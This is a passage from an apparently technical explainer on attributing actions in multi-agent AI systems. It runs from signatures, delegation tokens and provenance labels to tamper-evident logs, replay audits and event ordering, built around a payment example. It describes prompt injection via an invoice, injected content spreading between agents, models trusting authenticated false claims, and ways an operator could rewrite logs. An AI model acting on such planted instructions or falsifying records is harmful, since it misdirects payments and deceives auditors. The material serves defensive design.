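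A signed card makes it harder for an attacker to redirect the company's requests to another server. The signature does not cover the requests themselves, for which A2A relies on the connection and the caller's credentials. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that the receiving agent must check the caller's permissions for every operation, even a request to list existing tasks. The deployer must also decide how the caller gets its credentials, which an earlier version of the A2A Protocol explicitly puts outside the standard. A company that wants to be able to prove later what another firm's agent asked for has to add message signatures.

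### Who else could have used the key

A valid signature shows that somebody used a certain private key. In both SAGA and MAGIQ, the user generates the agent's keys, so the data firm's employee could keep a copy and sign as the researcher. This hardly matters in a dispute between the two firms, since the signature can be traced to the data firm either way. But an engineer who wants to know whether the agent or a person wrote the message needs other evidence.

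It also means a signature is mainly evidence against whoever controls the key. If the company shows the data firm three signed approvals from its own reviewers, the data firm may reply that the company could have signed them itself that morning.

Syros and colleagues considered a related problem, in which an agent copies itself to another device and gives the copy its keys. In SAGA, the copy gets no permissions beyond the original's, which limits the damage, but it has the same identity, so the two are indistinguishable in the record. MAGIQ's threat model also includes an attacker who can clone an agent along with its keys.

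If the three reviewers are instances that share one key, a single faulty instance could sign three approvals. The one-use numbers would not expose this, because the instance can pick a new number each time. Each reviewer therefore needs its own key, and the buyer should count approvals from different keys. Copying a key is especially dangerous with MAGIQ's type of signature, which uses a supply of one-time keys. Two copies that don't coordinate may use the same one-time key twice, which may let an outsider forge a signature.

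Someone can also steal a key. The owner can revoke it after discovering the theft, but the thief can backdate messages to before the revocation, and the data firm could invent a theft to escape a bill. Nobody can use cryptography to tell a real theft from an invented one. The two firms would do well to agree beforehand who bears any losses that occur before someone reports a key stolen.

### When the sender is not the author

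Suppose nobody has copied or stolen any keys, but a prompt injection in an invoice leads the researcher to sign a message with an outsider's account number. Every field in the message is true, because the researcher did send this number to this buyer for this invoice at this time. But the outsider supplied the account number without needing a key, and nothing in the signed message identifies them.

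Such text can also travel through several agents. Avizeh and colleagues review studies in which malicious content spread from agent to agent, including attacks that tricked a coordinating agent into giving subtasks to a malicious one. In the two-week test by Shapira and colleagues, agents accepted a false identity, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. A signature could have exposed the false identity but would have done little about the unsafe practices, because the agents that passed them on were who they appeared to be.

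Signatures are also a poor way to trace content through language models, because the models rewrite what they receive. If a coordinating agent summarises the researcher's message for the buyer, the researcher's signature won't verify against the summary, which carries only the coordinator's signature. To preserve the evidence of what the researcher sent, the coordinator has to attach the original signed message.

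An agent's memory can hide who wrote something in the same way. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes an agent that reads an unfinished discussion, concludes that a customer is on the enterprise plan, and saves this unchecked conclusion as a note. Four days later, a new session looks up the customer and gets the note back as a database record. If the memory system signed its records, the signature would be valid, but it would make the guess look even more like a fact.

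Ordinary mistakes spread too. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports a test of GPT-4o mini on 64 questions that the model could answer correctly by itself. When the prompt included a wrong draft, the model switched to a wrong answer in 25–28% of cases, compared with 1.6% without a draft.

### How much models care about the stated source

In that same experiment, telling the agent who sent the wrong draft had no significant effect on how carefully it treated the draft. The prompt credited the draft to a teammate, to an unverified tool or to nobody. A reminder that the evidence took precedence over the draft also made no significant difference. However, 64 questions are too few to reveal a small effect of either the label or the reminder.

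In other experiments, including the one by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues on correcting wrong claims, the stated source mattered a lot. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gave nine models the same wrong answers to arithmetic problems. All nine adopted the answers more often when they came from a tool than when they came from the user. They also adopted a user's answer more often when the user claimed to have read it off a calculator than when the user only claimed to believe it, with a median gap in uptake of 0.176. There was no calculator, so anyone who can write to the agent can gain the same advantage by making the same claim.

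How much a model favors text presented as its own depends on the model and the task. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that models deferred to a moral judgment much more often when the prompt presented it as their own earlier view, but the effect was far weaker in newer models. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated an answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when told they had written it. They still corrected every wrong answer in the comparison, regardless of who was named as its author.

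Authentication can even make a model more likely to act on a false claim. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) tested models on pairs of scenarios containing the same claim, true in one and false in the other, and recorded how often they chose a protected action. Where the claim was false, adding an authenticated identity and delegated authority made Claude choose the action 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and Nvidia's Nemotron 33 to 38 points more often. The increase was similar where the claim was true, so the models became more trusting but no better at telling true claims from false ones. Because the experiment changed identity and authority together, it can't show how much authentication contributed by itself.

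*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* also compared unsigned claims with claims that carried other cues about their origin. One such cue made no difference to Claude, which never acted on the false claim, or to Llama, which acted on it 98.3% of the time. Nemotron's rate of acting on the false claim fell from 50% to zero, but the model also acted much less often when the claim was true. A company can't predict from one model how another will react to the word "verified". It is safer for ordinary software to check the signature and reject an invalid message before the model sees it.

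### Labelling where content came from

A valid message with planted content would still pass that check. The usual solution is to label where the content came from as well as who sent the message. The researcher's message would then show that the account number came from an invoice emailed from an unknown address, and would include the invoice's digest. An investigator could trace the number to the email, and the buyer could refuse any account number that didn't come from the company's own list of suppliers.

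The buyer's software should enforce that rule too. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) labeled each piece of content with its source and told the models which sources to disregard. This reduced the influence of untrusted content on the models' choices, but much of that influence remained. A program that checks each label against a list of permitted sources doesn't have this weakness, provided the label is correct.

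Getting the labels right is the hard part, because a language model doesn't record which words in its input led to which words in its output. *LMLineage* (2026) tries to reconstruct these links from outside the model. Its software runs beside the agent and labels every input sentence with its source, such as a web page, the user's prompt or the agent's memory. For each sentence the agent writes, the software finds the input passages that best support it and gives it their labels, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software compares meanings because exact words may not match when the model paraphrases or translates.

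In the payment example, this would probably work for the account number, which appears in both the invoice and the message. It would be less reliable if the invoice contained the instruction "approve everything today", since a reviewer's later "approved" resembles nothing in the invoice. The labels are also estimates, so an arbitrator should give a score of 0.8 less weight than a signature.

Labels could also show when several opinions share one source. If all three reviewers approve the account number because the researcher's message looks convincing, the buyer receives three authentic signatures but only one piece of evidence. *LaunderBench* (2026) tests whether research agents notice when reports that look independent share a source.

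An agent that follows a planted instruction may also write a false label, so the software that first receives the invoice should attach and sign the label before any model reads the text. Existing systems are some way from doing this across a whole chain of agents. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, found that many systems record sources or tool calls, but few connect these records from one agent to the next. None of the descriptions it reviewed established that tampering with the records would always be detected. If the data firm's system labelled the invoice today, the label would probably be lost before the number reached the company's buyer.

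## Recording who authorised whom

An agent can sign a message correctly and label every source in it without having the right to make the request it contains. A bank that receives a transfer order from an agent therefore also needs to know whose money the agent may spend and who gave it that authority. After a loss, an investigator needs the same information, often about an agent that received its authority through intermediaries.

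Suppose the company in the payment example now sends its transfers through an outside payments firm. The finance director authorises the buyer to pay approved invoices of up to €10,000 each. For invoice 4711, which is for €4,200, the buyer passes on authority to pay only that invoice to the firm's payment agent, which then orders the transfer at the bank. The delegation chain runs from the director through the buyer to the payment agent. If the bank logs only "payment agent sent €4,200", an investigator can't tell whether the buyer asked for the transfer or the payment agent acted alone, or who at the company had allowed either of them to spend the money.

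*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without a record that connects the request to the purchase, the user doesn't know which of the three agents went wrong or whom to ask for a refund.

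### Inside a delegation token

Most online services already have a way to hand over limited authority. OAuth is a standard that lets a person give an application access to an account without giving it the password. An authorisation server issues the application a token, a signed statement of what the application may do. In 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, added a way to pass this authority on, called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693).

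In the payment example, the buyer already holds a token from the company's authorisation server. It sends the server this token, another token that identifies the payment agent, and a request for narrower authority. If the server's policy allows it, the server issues a new token for the payment agent to show to the bank. In simplified form, the new token looks like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "auth.company.example",
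  "sub": "finance-director",
  "aud": "bank.example",
  "exp": "3 March, 10:12",
  "authorization_details": {
    "type": "payment", "invoice": "4711", "max_amount": "4200 EUR"
  },
  "cnf": "fingerprint of the payment agent's key",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "buyer" }
  }
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the server that signed the token, and the subject (`sub`) is the person whose authority the agents are using. The audience (`aud`) is the only recipient that should accept the token, and `exp` is its expiry time. OAuth traditionally describes permissions with short labels called scopes, such as "payments.write", which are too coarse to express a spending limit. A later standard, RFC 9396, adds structured details such as an amount. The `cnf` entry ties the token to the payment agent's key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key.

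The `act` entry records the chain of delegation. The outer actor is the payment agent, which now holds the token, and the actor nested inside it is the buyer, which held the authority before. If the payment agent delegated to another agent, the new agent would become the outer actor and the other two would move one level down.

RFC 8693 treats the nested actors as history only, so the bank should base its decision on the current actor and the top-level entries. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token contains the finance director's name and no actor. The bank's log would then show a payment by the director, without any record of the agents.

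### Narrowing authority at every step

Each agent in a chain should be able to pass on some or all of its authority, but never more than it has. If $A_0$ is the set of actions that the director allows the buyer, $A_1$ the set that the buyer allows the payment agent, and so on, then

$$A_n \subseteq \dots \subseteq A_1 \subseteq A_0.$$

For a spending limit $L$ and an expiry time $e$, this means $L_{i+1} \le L_i$ and $e_{i+1} \le e_i$.

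| Grant | Limit | Purpose | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director to buyer | €10,000 per invoice | any approved invoice | 31 March |
| Buyer to payment agent | €4,200 | invoice 4711 | 3 March, 10:12 |

A grant of €12,000 from the buyer to the payment agent would break the rule. With token exchange, the company's server should refuse to issue it. But the bank sees only the final token, which doesn't contain the director's original limit, so it has to trust that the server enforced that limit. Reece regards this as a gap in RFC 8693 and wants a receiver in any organisation to be able to check the narrowing from the token alone (*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, 2026).

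Reece sets out requirements and deliberately proposes no mechanism. One way to meet this requirement would be for the payment agent to present the whole series of grants, each signed by the party that made it:

$$g_i = \mathrm{Sign}\bigl(sk_i,\ (pk_{i+1},\ A_i,\ e_i,\ H(g_{i-1}))\bigr).$$

Here $sk_i$ is the private key of the party making the grant, $pk_{i+1}$ is the public key of the party receiving it, and the hash $H(g_{i-1})$ ties each grant to the one before. The first grant has no predecessor, so it omits the hash. The bank would then make four checks:

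1. The director's public key, which the company has certified, verifies the first signature.
2. The key named in each grant verifies the signature on the next one.
3. No grant has a higher limit, a wider purpose or a later expiry than the grant before it.
4. The payment agent can prove that it holds the key named in the last grant.

The bank could do all this without contacting the company. Reece wants to avoid a call for every action because each call adds delay, fails if the other organisation's server is down, and reveals to that organisation where its agents are active. Without these calls, however, cancellation is slower. If the director withdraws the buyer's authority and the bank updates its list of cancelled grants every ten minutes, the buyer's old grants may work for up to ten more minutes. Reece therefore wants the receiver to set a maximum age for its list and refuse requests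 when the list is older than that.

The bank must also know that the company's key belongs to the company. This is easy for a bank and its customer, but harder for two organisations that have never dealt with each other. According to Reece, technology can deliver a stranger's key but can't eliminate the need to first tie that key to a real organisation. Later contacts can rely on that link, even when the organisation changes its keys.

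Narrowing each grant doesn't limit the total spent. If the director had set a monthly budget of €10,000 instead of a limit per invoice, the buyer could give €6,000 to each of two payment agents. Both grants would be narrower than the director's, yet together they would allow €12,000. A bank that sees one chain at a time can't detect this, so somebody has to keep a running total. Similarly, the payment agent could present its €4,200 token twice before it expires, unless the bank accepts only one transfer for each grant.

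A receiver also has to check the permissions of both the agent and the person it acts for. The payments firm's agent works for many companies and has general permission to order transfers. If an attacker tricks it into paying one customer's invoice from another customer's account, the bank won't detect this by checking only that general permission. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The bank therefore also has to check that the person the agent acts for may spend from that account. Giving the agent all of the director's permissions would be a poor solution, because anyone who took over the agent could then do everything the director can.

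For large payments, the company may want a person to approve each one. Reece would put that requirement into the grant, where later agents could make it stricter but not remove it. Each approval would apply to one exact payment, and the bank would accept it only once. The director also has to see the same account number that the bank receives, or an agent could show one number for approval and submit another. Even a valid approval can't prove that the director read the number carefully.

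### How much of the chain survives in a log

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a log preserves delegation chains. For each relevant action $s_i$, let $\rho(s_i)$ be the true chain from the agent that acted back to the original principal. Let $\hat\rho(s_i)$ be the part that an investigator can recover from the log, starting at the agent that acted and stopping at the first missing link. With $n$ relevant actions, attribution completeness is the share of actions with a fully recovered chain, and attribution chain depth is the average length of the recovered part:

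$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{\bigl|\{i : |\hat\rho(s_i)| = |\rho(s_i)|\}\bigr|}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{ACD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat\rho(s_i)|.$$

Suppose the buyer assigns the account lookup to the researcher, and the payment agent has a separate mail agent confirm the payment to the supplier. The log might then contain the following.

| Action | True chain | Names in the log | Recovered length | True length |
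|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up account | researcher, buyer, director | researcher, buyer | 2 | 3 |
| Request payment | buyer, director | buyer, director | 2 | 2 |
| Transfer money | payment agent, buyer, director | payment agent, director | 1 | 3 |
| Send confirmation | mail agent, payment agent, buyer, director | mail agent | 1 | 4 |

Only the second chain is complete, so attribution completeness is $1/4$. The chain depth is $(2+2+1+1)/4 = 1.5$, while the true chains average 3 in length. For the transfer, the log includes the director but not the buyer, so the recovered part stops after the payment agent.

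Neither number means much alone. Completeness is the same whether a chain is missing one link or three. A depth of 2 would be perfect for chains of two but poor for chains of six, so a report of depth should also give the true average. Both measures can be calculated only if the true chains are known, which is possible in a test but not usually in an investigation.

The paper reports no scores on these measures for real systems, and its evidence is more indirect. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 64% of them about tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Such faults make a log less trustworthy, but they don't show how often chains are missing. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the team ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615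 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

The team also tested Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Aegis stopped all 48 prepared attacks, wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. It records the agent that made the call and the current session, but not the full chain of authorisation behind the call. Keeping good records of individual actions therefore adds little delay, but recording the chain requires each agent to pass information along.

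If no log survives, an investigator may still be able to tell which agent wrote which part of a text. Another of the team's methods hides a statistical pattern, based on a secret key, in each agent's choice of words. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. In a test that removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to 22–24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The pattern can help identify which agent wrote a text, but not who authorised that agent. All three tools come from the same research group, which has not yet used them together for a complete audit of one system.

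If the company's log contains the amount of each payment but not the limit in force at the time, nobody can later use it to decide whether a payment complied. For this reason, Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a separate record for every change of authority, with the old permissions, the new ones, the event that caused the change and the party responsible. An investigator could then work out what each agent was allowed to do at any moment by reading these records in order.

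### Why the orchestrator shouldn't write the summary

*SARC* asks for more than the chain. For the transfer, a record with the framework's six parts (requester, planner, executor, tool, authority and constraints) might be:

$$(\text{accounts clerk},\ \text{buyer},\ \text{payment agent},\ \text{bank transfer},\ \text{finance director},\ \le €4{,}200).$$

The clerk who submitted the invoice asked for the payment but had no power to authorise it, and a plain delegation chain would leave the clerk out.

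If the buyer orchestrates the other agents and logs only "invoice 4711 paid", the log doesn't show which worker sent the money, under what limit, or after how many failed attempts. A mistake by the payment agent would look like the buyer's mistake. *SARC* calls this loss attribution dilution. Its remedy is a trace tree, which keeps each worker's actions as separate branches under the task that led to them. The orchestrator can still write a summary for people to read, as long as the summary doesn't replace the branches.

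Kühlewind and Birkholz start from the question of trust and reach a similar position. Under their architecture, each party records its own part, and the bank records the request as it arrived, not as the payment agent described it. An investigator can then compare the records. An agent's own log is useful for debugging, but an outsider who suspects that agent won't be convinced by it.

In *SARC*, workers also inherit the orchestrator's constraints, so an agent can't get around a spending limit by giving the job to another agent. The framework puts its checks in the software that runs the agents. In a simulated purchasing task, repeated with 50 random seeds, no action broke a hard limit when the checks were exact. Violations rose with errors in the checks and failures to apply them. The result supports enforcing limits outside the model, but it provides little evidence of how often a real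 company would write correct checks.

### Standards and drafts in late 2026

A company can build part of this today with published standards. The rest exists only in IETF drafts, which anyone can submit. A working group may adopt a draft and develop it further, but even an adopted draft isn't a finished standard.

| Status | Documents | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Published standards | OAuth 2.0, Token Exchange (RFC 8693), Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), DPoP (RFC 9449) | granting authority, passing it on, describing limits, tying tokens to keys |
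| Working-group drafts | Transaction Tokens, Identity Chaining, WIMSE architecture, AIMS | carrying authority through several services or organisations, identifying running software |
| Individual drafts | Kühlewind and Birkholz; Reece; two proposals called AAuth | linking audit records, requirements for delegation between organisations, authorising agents |

WIMSE, the IETF group that works on identity for software running across several systems, has a draft called AIMS on identity management for AI agents. Flanagan (2026) points out in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that the two AAuth proposals are unrelated. One extends OAuth, and the other has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. The OAuth group spent part of autumn 2026 discussing whether its older assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement, according to Flanagan's *OAuth Is Asking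 What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026).

The draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz, last revised in September 2026, is meant to join these pieces. It adds a shared identifier to every record of a task, so that an investigator can connect the user's request, the grants of authority and the resulting actions across several companies. It leaves three problems unsolved: a service that refuses to keep records, operators who collude in every role, and a model that pursues the wrong goals.

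In May 2026, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) requested an IETF session as a step towards forming a working group on the subject. The IETF declined on 6 July, but it held an AUDIT session at its November meeting in San Francisco. This was a "birds of a feather" session, where participants discuss whether a topic needs a working group. The agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions and gave half of the 90 minutes to use cases and an open discussion of the group's scope. Such a session can't adopt a standard, and the IETF's leadership must decide separately whether to form a group. The architecture remains an individual proposal.

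*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint OAuth and WIMSE discussion at that meeting about what a service should identify, including the difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it. The difference matters when the three reviewers share one model. Flanagan also warns that a chain of identifiers could let services piece together a person's activities. A service that books a flight may need proof that the agent can pay, but it doesn't need to know that the traveller is going to a job interview. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with an opaque identifier when a request leaves an organisation. That protects the people in the chain, but an outside investigator would then need the organisation's help to recover the chain.

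In *Back to the Future*, a post on NIST's cybersecurity blog, Fisher (2026) argues that AI agents need a strong identity foundation. The post sets no requirements, so for now a company has to choose its own mix of standards and drafts and agree on it with every firm whose agents it deals with.

### A valid chain and a wrong payment

Suppose every grant in the payment example is valid and the log is complete, but the €4,200 still goes to a stranger because the researcher supplied the wrong account number. An investigator who traces the authority for the transfer goes from the payment agent to the buyer to the director. The researcher is not on that path, having passed on information but no authority. To find the error, the investigator needs a separate record of which agent's output influenced which other agent's action. Nian and colleagues allow for this by replacing the chain with a network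 of influences when several agents produce an outcome together.

A broken chain of authorisation may be equally unhelpful, because an expired token, like any other rule violation, may not have affected where the money went.

Reece says that limits on authority don't stop an agent from misusing the authority it has, for example after a prompt injection. The chain also may not show which authority the agent used. If the payment agent has the director's saved password, it can present a valid token to one system and use the password to pay through another. To prevent this, the company has to keep such credentials away from its agents.

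The chain does give the investigator another possible cause, the breadth of the original grant. The director limited the amount but not the destination. If the grant had allowed transfers only to accounts on the company's supplier list, and the bank had checked that list, the transfer to the stranger would have failed despite the researcher's mistake and three careless approvals.

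## Keeping a log that cannot be changed unnoticed

Most of the evidence about what agents did is in logs, and after a loss someone may have a reason to edit one. In the payment example, suppose the software firm that supplied reviewer 2 also keeps the company's payment log. The firm might escape some of the blame by changing the log to show that reviewer 2 had refused. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such a change, though it doesn't prevent it.

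### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the digest of each entry depends on the digest of the entry before it. If entry $k$ has a sequence number $s_k$, a type $t_k$ such as "vote", and content $c_k$, its digest is

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1} \,\|\, s_k \,\|\, t_k \,\|\, H(c_k)),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ joins pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses a publicly known starting value in place of an earlier digest.

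Now the firm changes reviewer 2's approval to a refusal. The digests below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Original digest | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | researcher: account 40-1182 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | reviewer 1: approve | a94b | a94b |
| 3 | reviewer 2: approve, changed to refuse | 03d7 | e86f |
| 4 | reviewer 3: approve | 5b20 | 19c4 |
| 5 | buyer: €4,200 sent | f612 | 8ad3 |

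Entry 3 no longer matches its stored digest. If the firm replaces that digest too, entry 4 stops matching, and so on to the end of the log. An auditor who has kept only the last digest, f612, can therefore detect a change to any of the five entries.

But if nobody else has kept f612, the firm can recalculate every digest from entry 3 onwards and present a chain with no mismatches. *AuditWeave* (2026), a logging tool, records about 44,600 chained events per second on one processor core, and at that speed the firm could rebuild a chain of a million entries in about 22 seconds. Signing the entries doesn't prevent this if the firm holds the keys, because it can sign the new version too.

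### Checkpoints, witnesses and transparency logs

The remedy is for someone else to hold the latest digest. The firm might sign it every hour and send it to the company as a checkpoint. If the firm later changes an older entry, the new chain won't produce the signed digest. The firm can still change entries made since the last checkpoint unnoticed, so checkpoints should be frequent enough that it has to send one before it can find out whether a payment has gone wrong. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents, publishes its checkpoints on a blockchain.

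The firm could still keep two chains from the start, one with the approval and one with the refusal. It would send checkpoints from the first to the company and from the second to its insurer, and each would find its own version consistent. To catch this, the company and the insurer have to compare checkpoints or rely on witnesses. A witness is an independent party that signs a checkpoint only if it extends the last one the witness signed, so an honest witness won't sign checkpoints from both chains.

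Public transparency logs, which engineers first built to monitor website certificates, combine these ideas with a Merkle tree. The log hashes its entries' digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one digest, the root, is left. For four entries with digests $d_1$ to $d_4$, the root is

$$H\bigl(H(d_1 \| d_2) \,\|\, H(d_3 \| d_4)\bigr).$$

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies $d_4$ and $H(d_1 \| d_2)$. Anyone who has the entry can then recalculate the root and compare it with the one the witnesses signed. In a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 digests, and the checker doesn't have to see any other entry.

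A transparency log also records when each entry arrived, which helps with stolen keys. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes judging a signature by the log's time instead of the time the signer wrote in the message. Once the owner has revoked a key, a thief can then no longer get new messages accepted by backdating them, but messages the thief logged before the revocation are still accepted.

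### PeerReview

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes an accountability system for networks of machines whose owners don't trust one another. The system is based on hash chains and witnesses.

Each machine keeps its own chained log of everything it sends and receives. Suppose the researcher's machine sends the account number to the buyer's. It first logs the message as entry $k$, then attaches a signed commitment to its log so far:

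$$\alpha_k = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, (s_k, h_k)).$$

The buyer's machine checks that the digest covers the message, logs the message together with $\alpha_k$, and returns its own commitment. If the researcher's machine later drops the entry, its log will no longer match what it signed. The buyer's machine can't invent a message either, because it would need a matching commitment from the researcher's machine.

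Every machine also has a set of witnesses, usually other machines in the network. The buyer's machine forwards the commitments it receives from the researcher's machine to that machine's witnesses, which request all the log entries between the oldest commitment and the newest. The entries must form a single chain that contains every digest the researcher's machine has signed. This check exposes a machine that keeps two logs. In one example, a server with ten units of storage grants five to one client and eight to another. Each grant looks legitimate on its own, but a single log containing both would show that the server had promised more storage than it had.

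The witnesses then audit the machine by replay. They start a reference copy of the program the machine is supposed to run, restore a saved state, feed in the logged inputs and compare the outputs with the logged ones. A difference proves a fault, and anybody can repeat the check. If a machine doesn't answer, the others only suspect it, because it may just be slow, and they drop the suspicion once it answers.

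PeerReview gives two guarantees:

- Completeness: if a machine breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct machine, every correct machine eventually exposes or permanently suspects the culprit or a faulty accomplice. The same goes for suspecting a machine that never acknowledges a message.
- Accuracy: no correct machine ever exposes another correct machine or suspects it forever.

These guarantees rest on six assumptions. The programs must be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Messages must get through if the sender resends them often enough, and the hash function must be secure. Each machine needs an unforgeable signature tied to a unique identity, and the auditors need the reference program. Finally, each machine or at least one of its witnesses must be correct. If this last assumption fails, some faults may escape detection, but the system still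 won't label a correct machine faulty.

Witnesses are expensive. If up to a fraction $\varphi$ of $N$ machines may be faulty, full completeness takes $\varphi N$ witnesses per machine. Accepting a small probability $P$ that some machine has only faulty witnesses reduces the number to

$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln\bigl(1-(1-P)^{1/N}\bigr)}{\ln \varphi} \right\rceil.$$

For 1,000 machines, a tenth of them faulty, and $P = 0.001$, each machine needs six witnesses instead of 100. In tests on an email system, five witnesses per machine raised average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. When three faulty machines falsely reported not having a stored item, PeerReview exposed them after their first false answer. On a network of file servers, two witnesses per server cut throughput to about a third, because each server had to repeat the work of two others.

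### Replaying a language model

A company could use most of PeerReview for its agents, but not the replay check as it stands. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which one model was run 1,000 times on the same input, always taking the most probable next token, and produced 80 different outputs. PeerReview would treat any such difference as proof of a fault, so it would wrongly identify honest agents as faulty.

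An auditor could instead log the model's replies as external inputs and replay only the ordinary code around the model. This would show whether the buyer's software counted the approvals correctly. But PeerReview can't check whether external inputs are true, so it wouldn't detect a made-up model reply. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale.

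DiFR offers a statistical check on the replies themselves. The model's provider and the auditor use the same random seed, so both add the same random numbers $g_i$, scaled by the temperature $T$, to the model's scores $\ell_i$ for the possible next tokens. The token with the highest total, $z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$, is the one the model should produce. If the provider reports token $t^*$ and the auditor calculates $\hat t$, the discrepancy is

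$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*},$$

which is zero when they agree. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. Averaged over 300 tokens, the discrepancies distinguished a model almost perfectly from a compressed version of itself. The auditor still has to choose a threshold, and an honest provider can occasionally land on the wrong side of it. Cryptographers can prove exactly that a given model produced a given output, but one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needs about 44 minutes per token.

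Even perfect replay might not help with the wrong payment. If a planted instruction misled the researcher, the same model would probably make the same mistake when the auditor gave it the same invoice. Its output would match the reference program's, so the auditor would find no fault. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that their system enforces a protocol as written, not its intent. To show that an agent is at fault, an auditor needs a rule separate from the model, such as "pay only after two signed approvals".

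### Fair and complete verdicts

Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, give a general definition of what an auditor should be able to conclude from such rules. A judge $J$, which may be a program, examines a run of a protocol and issues verdicts. The basic statement is $\mathrm{dis}(a)$, meaning that party $a$ departed from its prescribed program, and a verdict can join several such statements with "and" or "or". The protocol's designer writes accountability constraints of the form

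$$\alpha \Rightarrow \psi_1 \mid \psi_2 \mid \dots \mid \psi_m,$$

where $\alpha$ describes something that went wrong and each $\psi_i$ is an acceptable verdict. The judge has to meet two demands:

- Fairness: every verdict that $J$ states is true.
- Completeness: whenever $\alpha$ occurs, $J$ states a verdict that implies at least one of the $\psi_i$.

Either demand is easy to meet alone. A judge who never accuses anyone is fair, and one who always accuses everyone is complete.

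The definition also shows how much stronger evidence can achieve. Take the earlier dispute, in which the buyer's log shows an approval from reviewer 2 and reviewer 2's own log shows a refusal. If the two agents share an authentication key, a fair judge can conclude only

$$\mathrm{dis}(\text{reviewer 2}) \lor \mathrm{dis}(\text{buyer}),$$

so one of them broke the rules but the judge can't tell which. If reviewers sign their votes and the buyer has to keep the signed copies, the judge can blame a single agent. Either the buyer produces a signed approval that reviewer 2's log contradicts, or it paid without keeping the approval it needed.

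Küsters and colleagues tested their definition on protocols for signing contracts, voting and auctions. They found that one protocol was unusable in practice and proposed a repair. But *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) points out that somebody has to write the constraints and design a judge for each protocol. A true verdict can also blame a deviation that made no difference, such as the buyer's failure to wait an hour before paying.

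*Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) defines a protocol as accountable if it can always determine which parties caused a violation. If A and B together expose one secret and A and C together expose another, the correct answer lists two causes, {A, B} and {A, C}. However, *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting* shows that finding every wrongdoer is impossible under realistic assumptions when several parties can deviate with or without coordination.

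A fair judge couldn't blame the three reviewers for the payment if their only prescribed task was to vote. The company would first have to add a rule such as "compare the account number with last year's invoice".

### What came before what

Suppose the log on reviewer 3's machine shows a refusal at 10:01 and the buyer's log shows the transfer at 10:02. If the two clocks differ by several minutes, these times don't settle whether the buyer ignored the refusal. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, showed how to order events without a common clock. Event $a$ happened before event $b$, written $a \to b$, in three cases:

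- Both belong to the same process, and $a$ came first.
- $a$ is the sending of a message, and $b$ is its receipt.
- There is an event $c$ such that $a \to c$ and $c \to b$.

Events $a$ and $b$ are concurrent if neither $a \to b$ nor $b \to a$. If the buyer's log shows the receipt of the refusal and then the transfer, the refusal happened before the transfer, whatever the clocks showed. If the receipt comes after the transfer, the refusal and the transfer are concurrent, and the buyer didn't know about the refusal when it paid.

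Machines can keep track of this with counters. Each machine adds one to its counter $C$ for every event and attaches the value to its messages. When a machine receives a message with value $C_m$, it sets its counter to $\max(C, C_m)+1$. If $a \to b$, then $a$ has the lower number. But a lower number doesn't prove that $a \to b$, because concurrent events can also get different numbers.

Lamport later commented on the paper that one event precedes another only if the first can causally affect the second. An investigator can therefore rule out any act that didn't happen before the loss. The remaining acts are only possible causes. For example, all three approvals may have reached the buyer before the transfer, along with a dozen status messages that made no difference.

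The order can also be wrong if messages are missing from the logs. In an example from the 1978 paper, someone makes a request on one computer and then phones a friend in another city, who makes a request on a second computer. The system may put the second request first, because no log contains the phone call. Two agents that exchange notes through an unlogged shared file would leave the same gap in the logs.

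### Who should write the log

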